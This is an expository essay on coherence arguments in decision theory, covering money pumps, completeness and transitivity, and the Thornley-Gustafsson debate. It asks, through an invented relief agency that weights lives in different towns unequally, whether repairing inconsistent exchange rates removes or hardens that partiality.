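# Coherence Pressure and Biased Weightings of Persons: Whether Consistency Removes or Hardens Partiality

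## What coherence asks of an agent, and what counts as a biased weighting

Decision theorists study how an agent, meaning anything that can weigh options and act on them, ought to choose. They mostly ask whether the agent's preferences are coherent, not whether its aims are good. Preferences are coherent if they are consistent enough for an observer to describe the agent as maximizing a single quantity. The usual examples are bets and purchases, but an agent can also have preferences about who lives and who dies, and it may count some people for more than others in inconsistent ways.

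A relief agency that serves two towns, A and B, might treat one life in A as equal to two in B when it hands out a scarce medicine, and do the reverse when it sends out rescue teams after a flood. Perhaps different staff wrote the two sets of guidelines and nobody compared them. Over a year, the agency may give up two lives in B to save one in A with medicine, and two in A to save one in B with rescue teams, leaving each town with one fewer survivor than if it had made neither trade.

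If the agency makes its choices coherent, its favouritism might disappear, so that a life counts the same in both towns. Or the agency might settle on one unequal rate, such as counting one life in A as equal to two in B, and apply it to both medicine and rescue. Either way, it no longer wastes lives by its own standards, but in the second case the people of B are worse off than before, because they have lost the one task in which the agency favoured them. The question is which of these outcomes occurs and what decides it.

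### The conditions on preference

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it takes X to be at least as good as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it also does not take Y to be at least as good as X, and it is indifferent between them if it takes each to be at least as good as the other. For example, the agency strictly prefers saving ten people in A to saving only five of those ten.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard conditions on such comparisons in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four:

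- Completeness: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. The agency can rank saving four people in A against saving five in B, or else it holds them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. If one life in A is at least as good as two in B, and two in B at least as good as three in a third town C, then one life in A is at least as good as three in C.
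- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome leaves the preference between them as it was. An agency that would rather save five people in A than six in B would also rather have an even chance of saving the five than an even chance of saving the six.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Saving five people for certain is as good as some chance of saving ten, with nobody saved otherwise.

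A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If saving five people has utility 5 and saving three has utility 3, the agent saves the five. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions exactly when the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

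Gambles also let us measure the agency's utilities. Suppose "nobody saved" has utility 0 and "one person in A saved" has utility 1. If the agency is indifferent between saving one person in B for certain and a one-in-two chance of saving one person in A, then saving the person in B has utility ½. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, stresses that such numbers describe an agent's outward choices and need not correspond to any figure in its head.

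### Weights and exchange rates

A simple way to write down how an agent counts different people is the weighted sum

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i in some outcome, wᵢ is the weight the agent gives that person, and V is the value of the whole outcome to the agent. If only survival is at stake, uᵢ is 1 for each person the agent saves and 0 for everyone else. If the agent also gives everyone in the same town the same weight, the sum simplifies to V = w_A·n_A + w_B·n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers saved in each town.

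With w_A = 2 and w_B = 1, saving three people in A has a value of 6. The agent prefers this to saving five people in B, which has a value of 5, but would rather save seven in B, which has a value of 7. The exchange rate is the ratio w_A / w_B, which is 2 here, so one life in A is worth two in B. Weights of 20 and 10 would produce the same choices because only the ratio matters.

A weight can show partiality only relative to an agreed measure of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilities drawn from each person's own preferences do not come in common units. Two people can rank the same holidays in the same order and take the same gambles over them, even though one is ecstatic about the best holiday and the other merely tolerates it. If someone doubles the numbers they use for one person's welfare and halves that person's weight, V stays the same. Counting each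 life saved as one unit avoids this problem, which is one reason lives make convenient examples.

The sum is also an assumption about what the agent wants. An agency might care more about the first ten lives it saves in each town than about the next ten. It could meet all four conditions and still have no single exchange rate, because its rate would change with the number of lives saved, according to a fixed rule. A changing rate is therefore not by itself a sign of incoherence. The four conditions also don't include anonymity, the requirement that swapping who receives which outcome makes no difference. Adding that requirement would make the weights equal.

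### Two kinds of partiality

An agent shows inconsistent partiality when it favours some people at rates that change with context or do not fit together. The relief agency does this because its use of medicine requires w_A / w_B to be 2, while its use of rescue teams requires the same ratio to be ½, and no pair of weights satisfies both. An agent shows consistent partiality when it applies one fixed set of unequal weights everywhere, as an agency would if it counted A double in every task.

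The agency could still defend itself by saying that a life saved by medicine and a life saved by a rescue team are different outcomes, and that it values them differently. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, grants the general point with the example of a creature that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature is not incoherent if a red ball really is worth more to it on Tuesdays. But this defence could excuse any behaviour, because for any sequence of actions one can invent a utility function that ranks that sequence highest.

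There are two replies. Grace's is that coherence depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it does. Grace compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car moves, but only the second couple has a conflict to settle. The other reply, from Gustafsson (2022) in *Money-Pump Arguments*, limits which differences between outcomes may count. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and argues that without some such limit every apparent violation would vanish under a finer description. On Grace's test, the agency is inconsistent if its staff care about people surviving and have no view on whether a pill or a helicopter saves them. Gustafsson's test would require showing that it is irrational to prefer pills to helicopters when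 survival is the same, which is harder. Grace's test is therefore easier to apply to a relief agency, since one can ask the staff. It becomes harder to apply when nobody can inspect the agent's motives.

### What can happen to the bias

When an agent repairs inconsistencies in its preferences, its weights may become equal (removal) or become fixed but unequal (hardening). Hardening is worse when the largest gap between any two weights ends up wider than it was at the start (amplification). Grace suggests, as a plausible hypothesis and not a finding, that the agent usually ends up close to where it began, with less conflict. For example, a creature that started out indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would probably settle on a number such as twelve, which would be hardening.

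There is a fourth possibility, which is that the agent does not complete its preferences at all. The agency could keep only the judgments on which its two guidelines agree. Both of them favour saving three people in A over one in B, and three in B over one in A. Where they disagree, as they do over ten lives in A against ten in B, the agency declines to rank. For the relief agency the possible end states look like this:

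| | One life in A equals, with medicine | One life in A equals, with rescue teams |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 lives in B | ½ a life in B |
| Removal | 1 life in B | 1 life in B |
| Hardening in favour of A | 2 lives in B | 2 lives in B |
| Hardening in favour of B | ½ a life in B | ½ a life in B |
| Amplification (one example) | 4 lives in B | 4 lives in B |
| Incomplete preferences | no single rate | no single rate |

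A small improvement to one option can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or has declined to rank them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If that person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would tip the choice. If it does not, the person has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap. Similarly, an agency that was indifferent between ten lives in A and ten in B would pick A if the number in A rose to eleven. The agency that keeps only its agreed judgments would still have no ranking.

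Whether an agent can leave such gaps is disputed. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think it governs the judgments an agent has and does not oblige the agent to have one about everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that resist comparison among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Most decision theorists still require that it be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other conditions. The relief agency could not meet even this weaker standard by keeping both its rates and calling the clash a gap; it would have to withdraw at least one of them.

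Gustafsson argues that gaps expose an agent to loss. An agency with a plan to save ten people in A might swap it for a plan to save ten in B, and then swap that for a plan to save nine in A, without ever acting against a preference. Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down, which forbids the last swap. He shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will meet, and it can reason backwards from the later ones.

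The disagreement is about whether past options may guide a present choice. Gustafsson holds that they may not, since an option the agent has already given up is a sunk cost. His objection bears on whether the agent is rational. Thornley's policy still seems to be enough for predicting that an agent could keep incomplete preferences without coming to harm, because an agent that follows it keeps its ten lives whether or not its reasons are rational.

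An agent with incomplete preferences may still favour some people, though. If ten people in each town need help and it can reach only one town, it has to do something, and the gap in its preferences does not determine how it chooses. It might toss a coin, or it might go to A every time out of habit, in which case its lack of a ranking would not help the people of B.

### Where the pressure comes from

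Coherence pressure is anything that pushes an agent to make its preferences coherent. Other people are one source, because someone may be able to run a money pump on an agent whose preferences clash. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Philosophers have used money pump arguments since the 1950s, mainly to show that certain preferences are irrational, which doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. But predicting what will happen to an actual agent depends heavily on whether someone will.

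The other source is the agent's own reflection. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) describes a chess-playing machine whose owner also wants it to play checkers. Before each move it has to decide which game to play, so it needs some way to weigh one against the other, even without an adversary. The relief agency would be in the same position once a manager read both guidelines side by side.

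An exploiter takes advantage of inconsistencies between an agent's rates, whereas an agent that reflects can also ask why A should count for more at all. It may then drop the favouritism or find new reasons for it. Developers who train a system can apply either kind of pressure from outside, by penalizing its losses or by correcting judgments they find indefensible.

Neither source is certain to have an effect. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which an agent would change without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which is difficult if the conflict lies in a logical relation among all its preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must treat them as a reason to become coherent, though it might instead decide they are fine because it approved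 of each trade. It must also be able to change its preferences. According to the page, the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace observes that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

### When partiality is a bias

Unequal weights are not always a fault. Most people think a mother may rescue her own child before a stranger's, and that a doctor may put her own patients ahead of people she has never met. In a survey of the ethics of partiality, Lange (2022) distinguishes permissible partiality, the freedom not to do what is impartially best, from required partiality, the duty to give priority to family, friends and other intimates. These permissions may have limits. Seglow (2017), in *Parental partiality and justice*, describes two ways to reconcile parents' attachments with egalitarian justice. One restricts parents' rights to what a particular kind of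 valuable relationship with their children involves, and the other builds moral constraints into parental partiality itself.

Partiality is also always partiality in some respect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality, someone choosing an accountant may be impartial about the candidates' age and gender while thinking only of her own interests. Similarly, the relief agency might treat men and women alike but still favour one town.

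"Biased" therefore needs a narrower meaning than "unequal". From here on, a weighting is biased if the agent or its makers would not defend it. That depends on who is weighing whom and on what grounds, not only on the number. A father who counts his daughter's life as worth two strangers' can say why. If a hospital's triage software counted one district's patients double because of a quirk in its records, its makers would presumably want to correct the weighting, even if the software applied it consistently.

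## Trading lives between three groups: what a money pump can punish

Suppose the relief agency now serves patients in three towns, A, B and C. Each town faces a different strain of an illness and needs its own medicine, and one dose saves one life. The agency treats one life in A as worth two in B, one in B as worth two in C, and one in C as worth two in A.

The agency starts with eight doses for C. A supplier offers four doses for B in exchange, and the agency accepts because it counts four lives in B as equal to eight in C. It then accepts two doses for A in return for those four, and finally one dose for C in return for those two. The supplier has gained seven doses, and the agency can now save one person in C instead of eight.

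The agency is indifferent to each of these swaps, so it might have refused them. The supplier can prevent this by offering slightly better terms. If the agency has 800 doses for C, the supplier can offer 401 for B in exchange, then 201 for A, then 101 for C. By the agency's own rates, 401 lives in B are worth 802 in C, 201 in A are worth 402 in B, and 101 in C are worth 202 in A. The agency strictly prefers every swap, yet it ends up with 699 fewer doses than it started with.

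### When exchange rates fit together

Let r_XY be the number of lives in town Y that the agency treats as equal to one life in town X. Here r_AB, r_BC and r_CA are all 2. An agency with n doses for C will swap them for n / r_BC doses for B, then for n / (r_BC × r_AB) doses for A, and then for n / (r_BC × r_AB × r_CA) doses for C. Each round trip divides its stock by

P = r_AB × r_BC × r_CA

which is 8 in this case. If P were less than 1, the supplier could run the swaps in the other direction, from C to A to B and back to C, and each round trip would multiply the stock by P. The agency is safe in both directions only if P = 1.

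The same condition applies to any closed loop of trades, however many groups there are. The two-town agency, whose rates for medicine and rescue conflicted, failed it on a loop of two, where the product was 4.

Fixed weights always meet the condition. If every rate is a ratio of weights, so that r_XY = w_X / w_Y, then

P = (w_A / w_B) × (w_B / w_C) × (w_C / w_A) = 1

because every weight cancels. The converse also holds. If the rates around every loop multiply to 1, set w_C = 1, w_A = r_AC and w_B = r_BC. The three-town loop gives r_AB = 1 / (r_BC × r_CA). The two-town loop between A and C gives r_CA = 1 / r_AC. Putting these together, r_AB = r_AC / r_BC = w_A / w_B. The rates are therefore safe exactly when they are ratios of fixed weights. With ten towns there are 45 pairs but only nine rates to choose freely, so staff who set all 45 separately would have plenty of chances to contradict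 themselves.

Many different weights pass this test:

| | Start | After first swap | After second swap | After third swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's cyclic rates | 8 in C | 4 in B | 2 in A | 1 in C |
| Weights of 1:1:1 for A, B and C | 8 in C | 8 in B | 8 in A | 8 in C |
| Weights of 1:10:100 for A, B and C | 8 in C | 80 in B | 800 in A | 8 in C |

An agency with the last set of weights would let 799 people in A die to save eight in C, and no supplier could drain its stock through a cycle of trades. The agency with cyclic rates could prevent such losses by changing any one of its three rates, and its final weights would depend on which one it changed.

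A similar result holds for gambles. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti required that a person's preferences over gambles never commit them to contracts that guarantee a loss. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), preferences over a rich enough set of gambles meet this requirement if and only if a single price function represents them, where the price of a combined gamble is the sum of the prices of its parts. A person who meets the requirement can still think rain likely or unlikely, much as the agency can still favour any town.

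### Why fixed weights are safe, equal or not

Suppose the agency has fixed weights and accepts a swap only if it raises V, the weighted sum of lives saved. Call its successive positions x₀, x₁, …, xₖ. Then

V(x₀) < V(x₁) < … < V(xₖ)

and so V(xₖ) > V(x₀). If it also accepts swaps that leave V unchanged, V still never falls. A money pump has to leave the agent worse off by its own standards, and here that would mean a lower V, so no series of trades the agency accepts can be one.

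The proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights. They could be equal, or the agency could give B a weight of zero. B's weight could even be negative, in which case the agency would count deaths in B as a gain.

A supplier who values all doses equally could still profit from such an agency. With weights of 1:10:100, the agency would give up 999 doses for A to get ten for C, because V would rise from 999 to 1,000. The supplier would gain 989 doses. But to get the ten doses for C back, the supplier would have to hand over at least 1,000 for A, so the swap is not a money pump, even though it is terrible for the people of A.

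The proof covers a finite series of trades with known results. When outcomes are uncertain, an agency that maximizes expected V may lose through bad luck, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Endless series are harder. Suppose a supplier offers one extra dose at every step but takes back all the gains, plus a fee, if the agency never stops. Every step raises V, yet an agency that accepts every offer ends up with a lower V than it started with. Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent who looks ahead would foresee this, so rationality can't require it to accept every offer. An agency with equal weights faces the same puzzle, whether or not that reply succeeds.

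### The arguments in the literature

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gave the first example of a money pump. Mr. S. can choose between three jobs: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. Since he always prefers some other job to the one he has, the department head can keep taking a bribe for each change of job indefinitely.

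Davidson and colleagues use the example to defend the first of three conditions on a rational ranking, that preference must be transitive. The second is that equality in preference must also be transitive. Otherwise someone who held each option in a series equal to the next would trade the first for the last through a chain of even swaps, despite believing the first was better. The third is that, for any two options in the set, the person must either prefer one or hold them equal. They note that mountains ranked by height meet the same conditions. So do all six ways of ranking timocracy, oligarchy and democracy from best to worst. They state that they do not derive any particular value judgments from such formal requirements.

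As Piper (2014) points out in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Mr. S.'s choices would be irrational even without the bribes, because they are inconsistent. Piper also argues that a cycle can only appear over several choices. If Mr. S. chose once from all three jobs, he would only reveal which one he liked most. Similarly, one decision covering all three towns would not expose the agency's cycle.

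The simple pump works only if the agency is short-sighted. If the agency knew about all three offers in advance, it would realize that accepting the second leads to the third, and so to 101 doses for C. It would rather keep 401 doses for B, so it would stop after the first swap and lose nothing by its own standards.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. In a version with the relief agency, the supplier starts by asking for a fee to go away. If the agency refuses, the supplier offers 201 doses for A in exchange for its 800 for C, and if it refuses again, 401 doses for B. The agency reasons backwards:

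1. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers 401 lives in B to 800 in C.
2. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between 201 in A and 401 in B, and it would take the 201.
3. Refusing the fee thus means ending up with 201 doses for A. The agency would rather have even 101 doses for C, so it is willing to pay a fee of 699.

It could have kept all 800 doses by refusing three times. Foresight doesn't help, because the agency can foresee that it will not refuse.

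Cycles are the easiest target. Gustafsson goes on to argue for each of the four conditions for maximizing expected utility.

**Completeness.** Suppose the agency will not rank ten lives in A against ten in B, even if one side loses one or two lives. It has ten doses for A and knows that up to four offers are coming, but it will see each new offer only if it refuses the one before. The first offer would leave it with nine doses for A, the second with eight for A, the third with ten for B, and the fourth with nine for B. If it refuses all four, it keeps its original ten for A. It might accept the fourth offer, so at the third it would play safe and take ten for B. It might therefore accept or refuse the second, and could end up with eight for A. To avoid that risk, it accepts the first offer and gives up a dose it could have kept.

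**Transitivity.** An agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. The agency did this when it was indifferent to each swap that took C from eight doses to one, but preferred giving C eight doses to giving C one. Gustafsson turns such cases into strict cycles by making some of the options slightly worse, much as the supplier's better terms did. The argument assumes completeness.

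**Independence.** Suppose the agency prefers saving five people in A to saving six in B, but prefers an even chance of saving the six to an even chance of saving the five. It holds the even chance of saving the six. Unless the agency pays a small fee now, the supplier will offer to swap the six for the five if the gamble succeeds. The agency knows it would accept the swap, which would turn its gamble into the one it likes less, so it pays. This pump alone doesn't show that every violation of independence is irrational. To show that, Gustafsson also assumes completeness and transitivity.

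**Continuity.** Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for this condition. Suppose the agency puts A above B absolutely, and considers B only to break ties. It would then give up any number of lives in B for any chance, however small, of saving one in A. A supplier could take a fixed payment from it in return for almost nothing, though the agency would still get a small chance of something it values more. No finite weight can describe such an agency. Yet each swap it accepts moves it up a single consistent ranking, so it cannot be led to a sure loss, and the strict form of the argument does not rule out its preferences.

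The letters in these arguments can stand for jobs, cups of coffee or lives. If someone swapped the names of the towns throughout, every step would still work. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free and that only the options still open should guide a choice, but he does not assume anonymity.

One of his principles treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. Using it to treat a life in A and a life in B as the same would mean assuming that rationality requires indifference between those lives. That assumption already rules out unequal weights, so the supplier's offers would add nothing to the argument.

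### Whether the arguments force coherence

Thornley argues that no "coherence theorem" shows that agents who cannot be described as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose something worse than an option they could have had. People in AI safety often take the theorems to show this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four conditions to a utility function and does not concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than some alternative in at least one situation and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

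Thornley thinks Gustafsson's arguments don't fill the gap, because they rest on assumptions an agent might not satisfy. Thornley's policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option already turned down blocks the four-offer pump. The policy forbids the agency to take nine doses if it has refused ten for B, or eight if it has refused nine for A. It can therefore refuse the first offer and be sure of ending with ten doses for one of the towns.

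Yudkowsky replied that one could supply the missing pieces. If an agent has cyclic preferences, someone can charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it has no preference between two goods, someone can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent shouldn't object. He argued that combining these points with the complete class theorem gives a coherence theorem. He compared Thornley's counterexample to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for a concrete case of an agent that acts effectively without being coherent.

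Thornley answers that the penny trades rule out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, and that his policy gives the agent a reason to refuse some swaps between goods it can't rank. This seems right. Yudkowsky's argument for completeness assumes an agent that accepts any swap it doesn't actively oppose, and an agent that remembers what it has refused need not do that. But Thornley's claim is narrower than his slogan suggests. He grants that someone trying to build the most powerful agent possible might well get something close to an expected utility maximizer, but denies that these arguments make it likely that an agent without complete preferences will later turn into one.

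The dispute does not affect the agency with cyclic rates. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not rely on completeness, and Thornley's defence applies only to agents whose strict preferences are transitive. To avoid the money pump, the agency would have to act against one of its preferences or change it.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects the prediction that developers and competition will eliminate exploitable AI systems until only expected utility maximizers remain. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Three directors of the relief agency might each have a consistent ranking of the towns and still vote two to one for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Boards presumably keep voting because such cycles rarely do them much harm, or because voting has other benefits.

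An agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens. To exploit the agency, the supplier in the example must know its rates, want to take advantage of them and have medicine for all three towns. Bales argues that immunity also has drawbacks. The effort could go into other abilities, and full consistency across finely described outcomes may take more computation than any agent can manage. An AI system that trains its successor faces another drawback. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor must lack one of those preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to replace C with A, which the original system regards as a step down.

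Bales concludes that concern about exploitation will probably push AI systems towards coherence, but not all the way. He expects the push to be strongest in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. He weighs plausible costs against plausible benefits without measuring either, but his conclusion gives a reason to expect the agency to repair its rates unevenly. It might fix the rates that suppliers can see and leave the others alone.

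### An agent that will not rank A against B

An agency might avoid cycles without choosing a single rate if it ranks two options only when every rate in some range gives the same ranking. If it accepts every value of w_A / w_B from ½ to 2 as reasonable, it does not rank ten lives in A against any number from six to nineteen in B.

Several authors treat incomplete preferences in this way. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. It then shows that, under certain conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that no single function can. Davidson and colleagues instead required a ranking only among comparable options. They doubted that it makes sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*.

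If the agency makes only the swaps it prefers, V rises at every rate in its range, and the proof for fixed weights applies at each rate. The agency risks being money-pumped only if it also accepts swaps between plans it can't rank, and for those swaps it needs a rule such as Thornley's.

Leaving the rate open doesn't make the agency impartial, though. A range from ½ to 2 treats the towns symmetrically, but a range from 2 to 4 favours A. An agency with the second range couldn't rank ten lives in A against thirty in B, yet it would always save ten in A over ten in B. A supplier couldn't exploit this favouritism, just as he couldn't exploit a fixed rate of 3.

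Outsiders may also mistake such an agency for an inconsistent one. If an interviewer repeatedly makes it choose between ten lives in A and ten in B, without letting it decline, it might sometimes pick A and sometimes B. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the data developers use to align AI systems with human values on these grounds. People usually have to say which of two answers they prefer, even when they find the two incomparable, and the paper argues that this can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

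### Retaliation and lost cooperation

Unequal weights can still lead to a loss if other people object to them. Suppose the agency has fixed weights of 10 for A and 1 for B, and 100 doses that work in either town. The only road to A crosses a bridge that B's council controls. If the agency sends everything to A, the council closes the bridge and only 50 doses get through, for a value of 500. If it gives B 30 doses, the bridge stays open, the other 70 reach A, and the value is 730.

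The agency will share its doses, but its weights have not changed, so if someone built a second bridge, it would send all 100 to A again. An agency with equal weights could face similar pressure if A's council controlled a road to B and demanded priority. How much an agency loses depends on who holds the bridge and what they want. Bales observes that most real exploitation relies on economic power, threats or deceit, none of which requires the victim to be incoherent.

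A stronger version of the objection involves cooperation. Suppose there are two agencies, one that gives A ten times the weight of B and another that does the reverse. Each can lend its lorries to the other or keep them:

| | Survivors in A | Survivors in B | Value to the agency favouring A | Value to the agency favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lend | 80 | 80 | 880 | 880 |
| Only the agency favouring B lends | 90 | 40 | 940 | 490 |
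| Only the agency favouring A lends | 40 | 90 | 490 | 940 |
| Neither lends | 60 | 60 | 660 | 660 |

Each agency does better by keeping its lorries, whatever the other does, so neither lends and both end up with 660 instead of the 880 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Two agencies with equal weights would avoid it, because each would want the most survivors and so both would lend. These agencies would therefore have done better with equal weights, even as measured by their own unequal weights.

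But neither agency is incoherent, and neither could have reached 880 alone. Gustafsson distinguishes such cases from money pumps in reply to a philosopher who compared money pumps to prisoner's dilemmas. The players in a prisoner's dilemma lose out because their preferences differ. The victim of a money pump has no such excuse, since it has the same preferences throughout and could have kept what it had by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that his argument against cycles does not aim to show that avoiding them is useful.

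The two agencies could also escape the dilemma by sharing a bias. If both gave A ten times the weight of B, they would agree that the second row of the table was best, and the agency that had favoured B would willingly lend its lorries. They would cooperate fully, but B would have 40 survivors, down from 60 when the agencies favoured different groups.

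## Repairing inconsistent rates: when the gap closes and when it widens

An agency whose exchange rates fail the loop condition has to change at least one of them to be safe from money pumps, but the condition does not determine which. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (Koczkodaj, Smarzewski and Szybowski, 2020) gives the example of someone who judges A three times better than B, B twice as good as C, and A five times better than C. Changing the 5 to 6 would make these judgments consistent, since 3 × 2 = 6, but any or all of the three could be wrong, and one can't tell which from the numbers alone.

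The philosopher John Broome holds that the requirements of rationality usually have "wide scope", meaning that they rule out a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to drop. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C, can make their preferences transitive by coming to prefer A to C or by giving up one of the first two preferences.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, formalize Broome's account of reasoning as a process in which a person forms new attitudes from existing ones. They argue that such reasoning can make preferences transitive but cannot make them consistent. For example, the agency with cyclic rates prefers saving a life in A to one in B, and one in B to one in C, so it can reason its way to preferring A to C. But it already prefers C to A, so it would then hold both preferences. To resolve the conflict,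 it needs a rule for deciding which preferences to give up.

### Two agencies and one repair rule

A common rule is to change the rates as little as possible overall. The changes can be measured in doublings, so that going from 1:1 to 2:1 is one doubling and going from 2:1 to 8:1 is two. A rate's base-2 logarithm counts its doublings. On this scale, favouring A by 2:1 is as far from equality as favouring B by 2:1. The rule is then to choose the consistent rates with the smallest total squared change in these logarithms.

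For three towns, let x, y and z be the logarithms of the rates for A over B, B over C, and A over C. The rates fit together when x + y = z, so the mismatch is m = x + y − z. Squaring makes one large change cost more than several small ones, so the cheapest repair spreads the mismatch evenly:

x′ = x − m/3, y′ = y − m/3, z′ = z + m/3

*On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (Koczkodaj and Szybowski, 2015) gives the same formulas in terms of the rates themselves.

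Consider how the rule works on two agencies. Both are invented examples, with every rate set at 2:1 to keep the arithmetic short.

The cyclic agency favours A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its logarithms are x = 1, y = 1 and z = −1, where z is negative because the agency counts a life in A as half a life in C. The mismatch is 3, so each logarithm moves by 1, to 0. The repaired rates are 1:1:1, which removes the bias.

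The near-first agency counts whichever of two towns is nearer to its headquarters double. A is the nearest and C the farthest, so it favours A over B, B over C, and A over C. Here x = y = z = 1 and the mismatch is 1. The repair gives x′ = y′ = 2/3 and z′ = 4/3, which correspond to these rates:

- A over B: 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59
- B over C: 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59
- A over C: 2^(4/3) ≈ 2.52

The gaps between neighbouring towns have shrunk, but the largest gap, between A and C, has grown from 2 to 2.52, which is amplification. The agency used to treat 10 lives in A as equal to 20 in C, and now treats them as equal to about 25.

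The largest gap also widens in an example from Koczkodaj and Szybowski, where rates of 2, 3 and 5 become about 1.88, 2.82 and 5.31. But it can also shrink. Koczkodaj and colleagues repair rates of roughly 7.4, 20.1 and 1,097, and get 14.4, 39.1 and 563. The repair widens the gap between A and C when the two smaller steps multiply to more than the direct rate between them, as 2 × 2 does for the near-first agency. It narrows the gap when the steps multiply to less, as in the last example, where their product is only about 148.

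### Other rules, other weights

An agency could instead keep two of its rates and recalculate the third. This gives each agency three more ways to become consistent:

| Repair | Cyclic agency's weights (A:B:C) | Near-first agency's weights (A:B:C) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest squared change | 1:1:1 | 2.52:1.59:1 |
| Keep A–B and B–C | 4:2:1 | 4:2:1 |
| Keep A–B and A–C | 2:1:4 | 2:1:1 |
| Keep B–C and A–C | 1:4:2 | 2:2:1 |

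The near-first agency might end up counting A four times as much as C, or treating B and C as equals. The cyclic agency does worse, because changing only one rate always doubles its largest gap, and any of the three towns could become the favourite. It reaches equal weights under the squared-change rule because that rule treats all three towns alike. If A, B and C each moved one place round the cycle, the agency's rates would look the same, so a rule that ignores the towns' names gives no reason to favour any of them.

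Even "the smallest change" is ambiguous. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) also consider minimizing the total absolute change, which makes the result less sensitive to a single outlying judgment. For these two agencies, all four repairs in the table tie under that rule. The cyclic agency's rates move by a total of three doublings whichever repair it chooses, and the near-first agency's move by one.

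An agency could also give some comparisons more importance than others. Suppose the near-first agency has rarely had to choose between A and C, so it counts changes to that rate half as much as changes to the others. The smallest squared change then produces rates of 1.68, 1.68 and 2.83. Koczkodaj and colleagues show more generally that the nearest consistent rates depend on how one measures distance, which they consider an important finding.

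The choice of rule matters more as the number of groups grows. With ten towns in a line, the near-first agency has 45 rates, all 2:1. Minimizing the squared change makes the nearest town count about 3.5 times as much as the farthest. Keeping the nine rates between neighbouring towns makes it count 512 times as much, because the weight doubles at each step. Keeping the nine rates that involve the nearest town makes the other nine towns count equally, each half as much as the nearest.

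### The circular part and the ranking part

Jiang and colleagues explain why the squared-change rule removes one agency's bias and not the other's. They show that any set of pairwise comparisons splits in exactly one way into two parts. One part is a ranking, given by the differences between scores assigned to the options. The other is circular, meaning each option's advantages over some rivals exactly cancel its disadvantages against others. The repair deletes the circular part and keeps the ranking.

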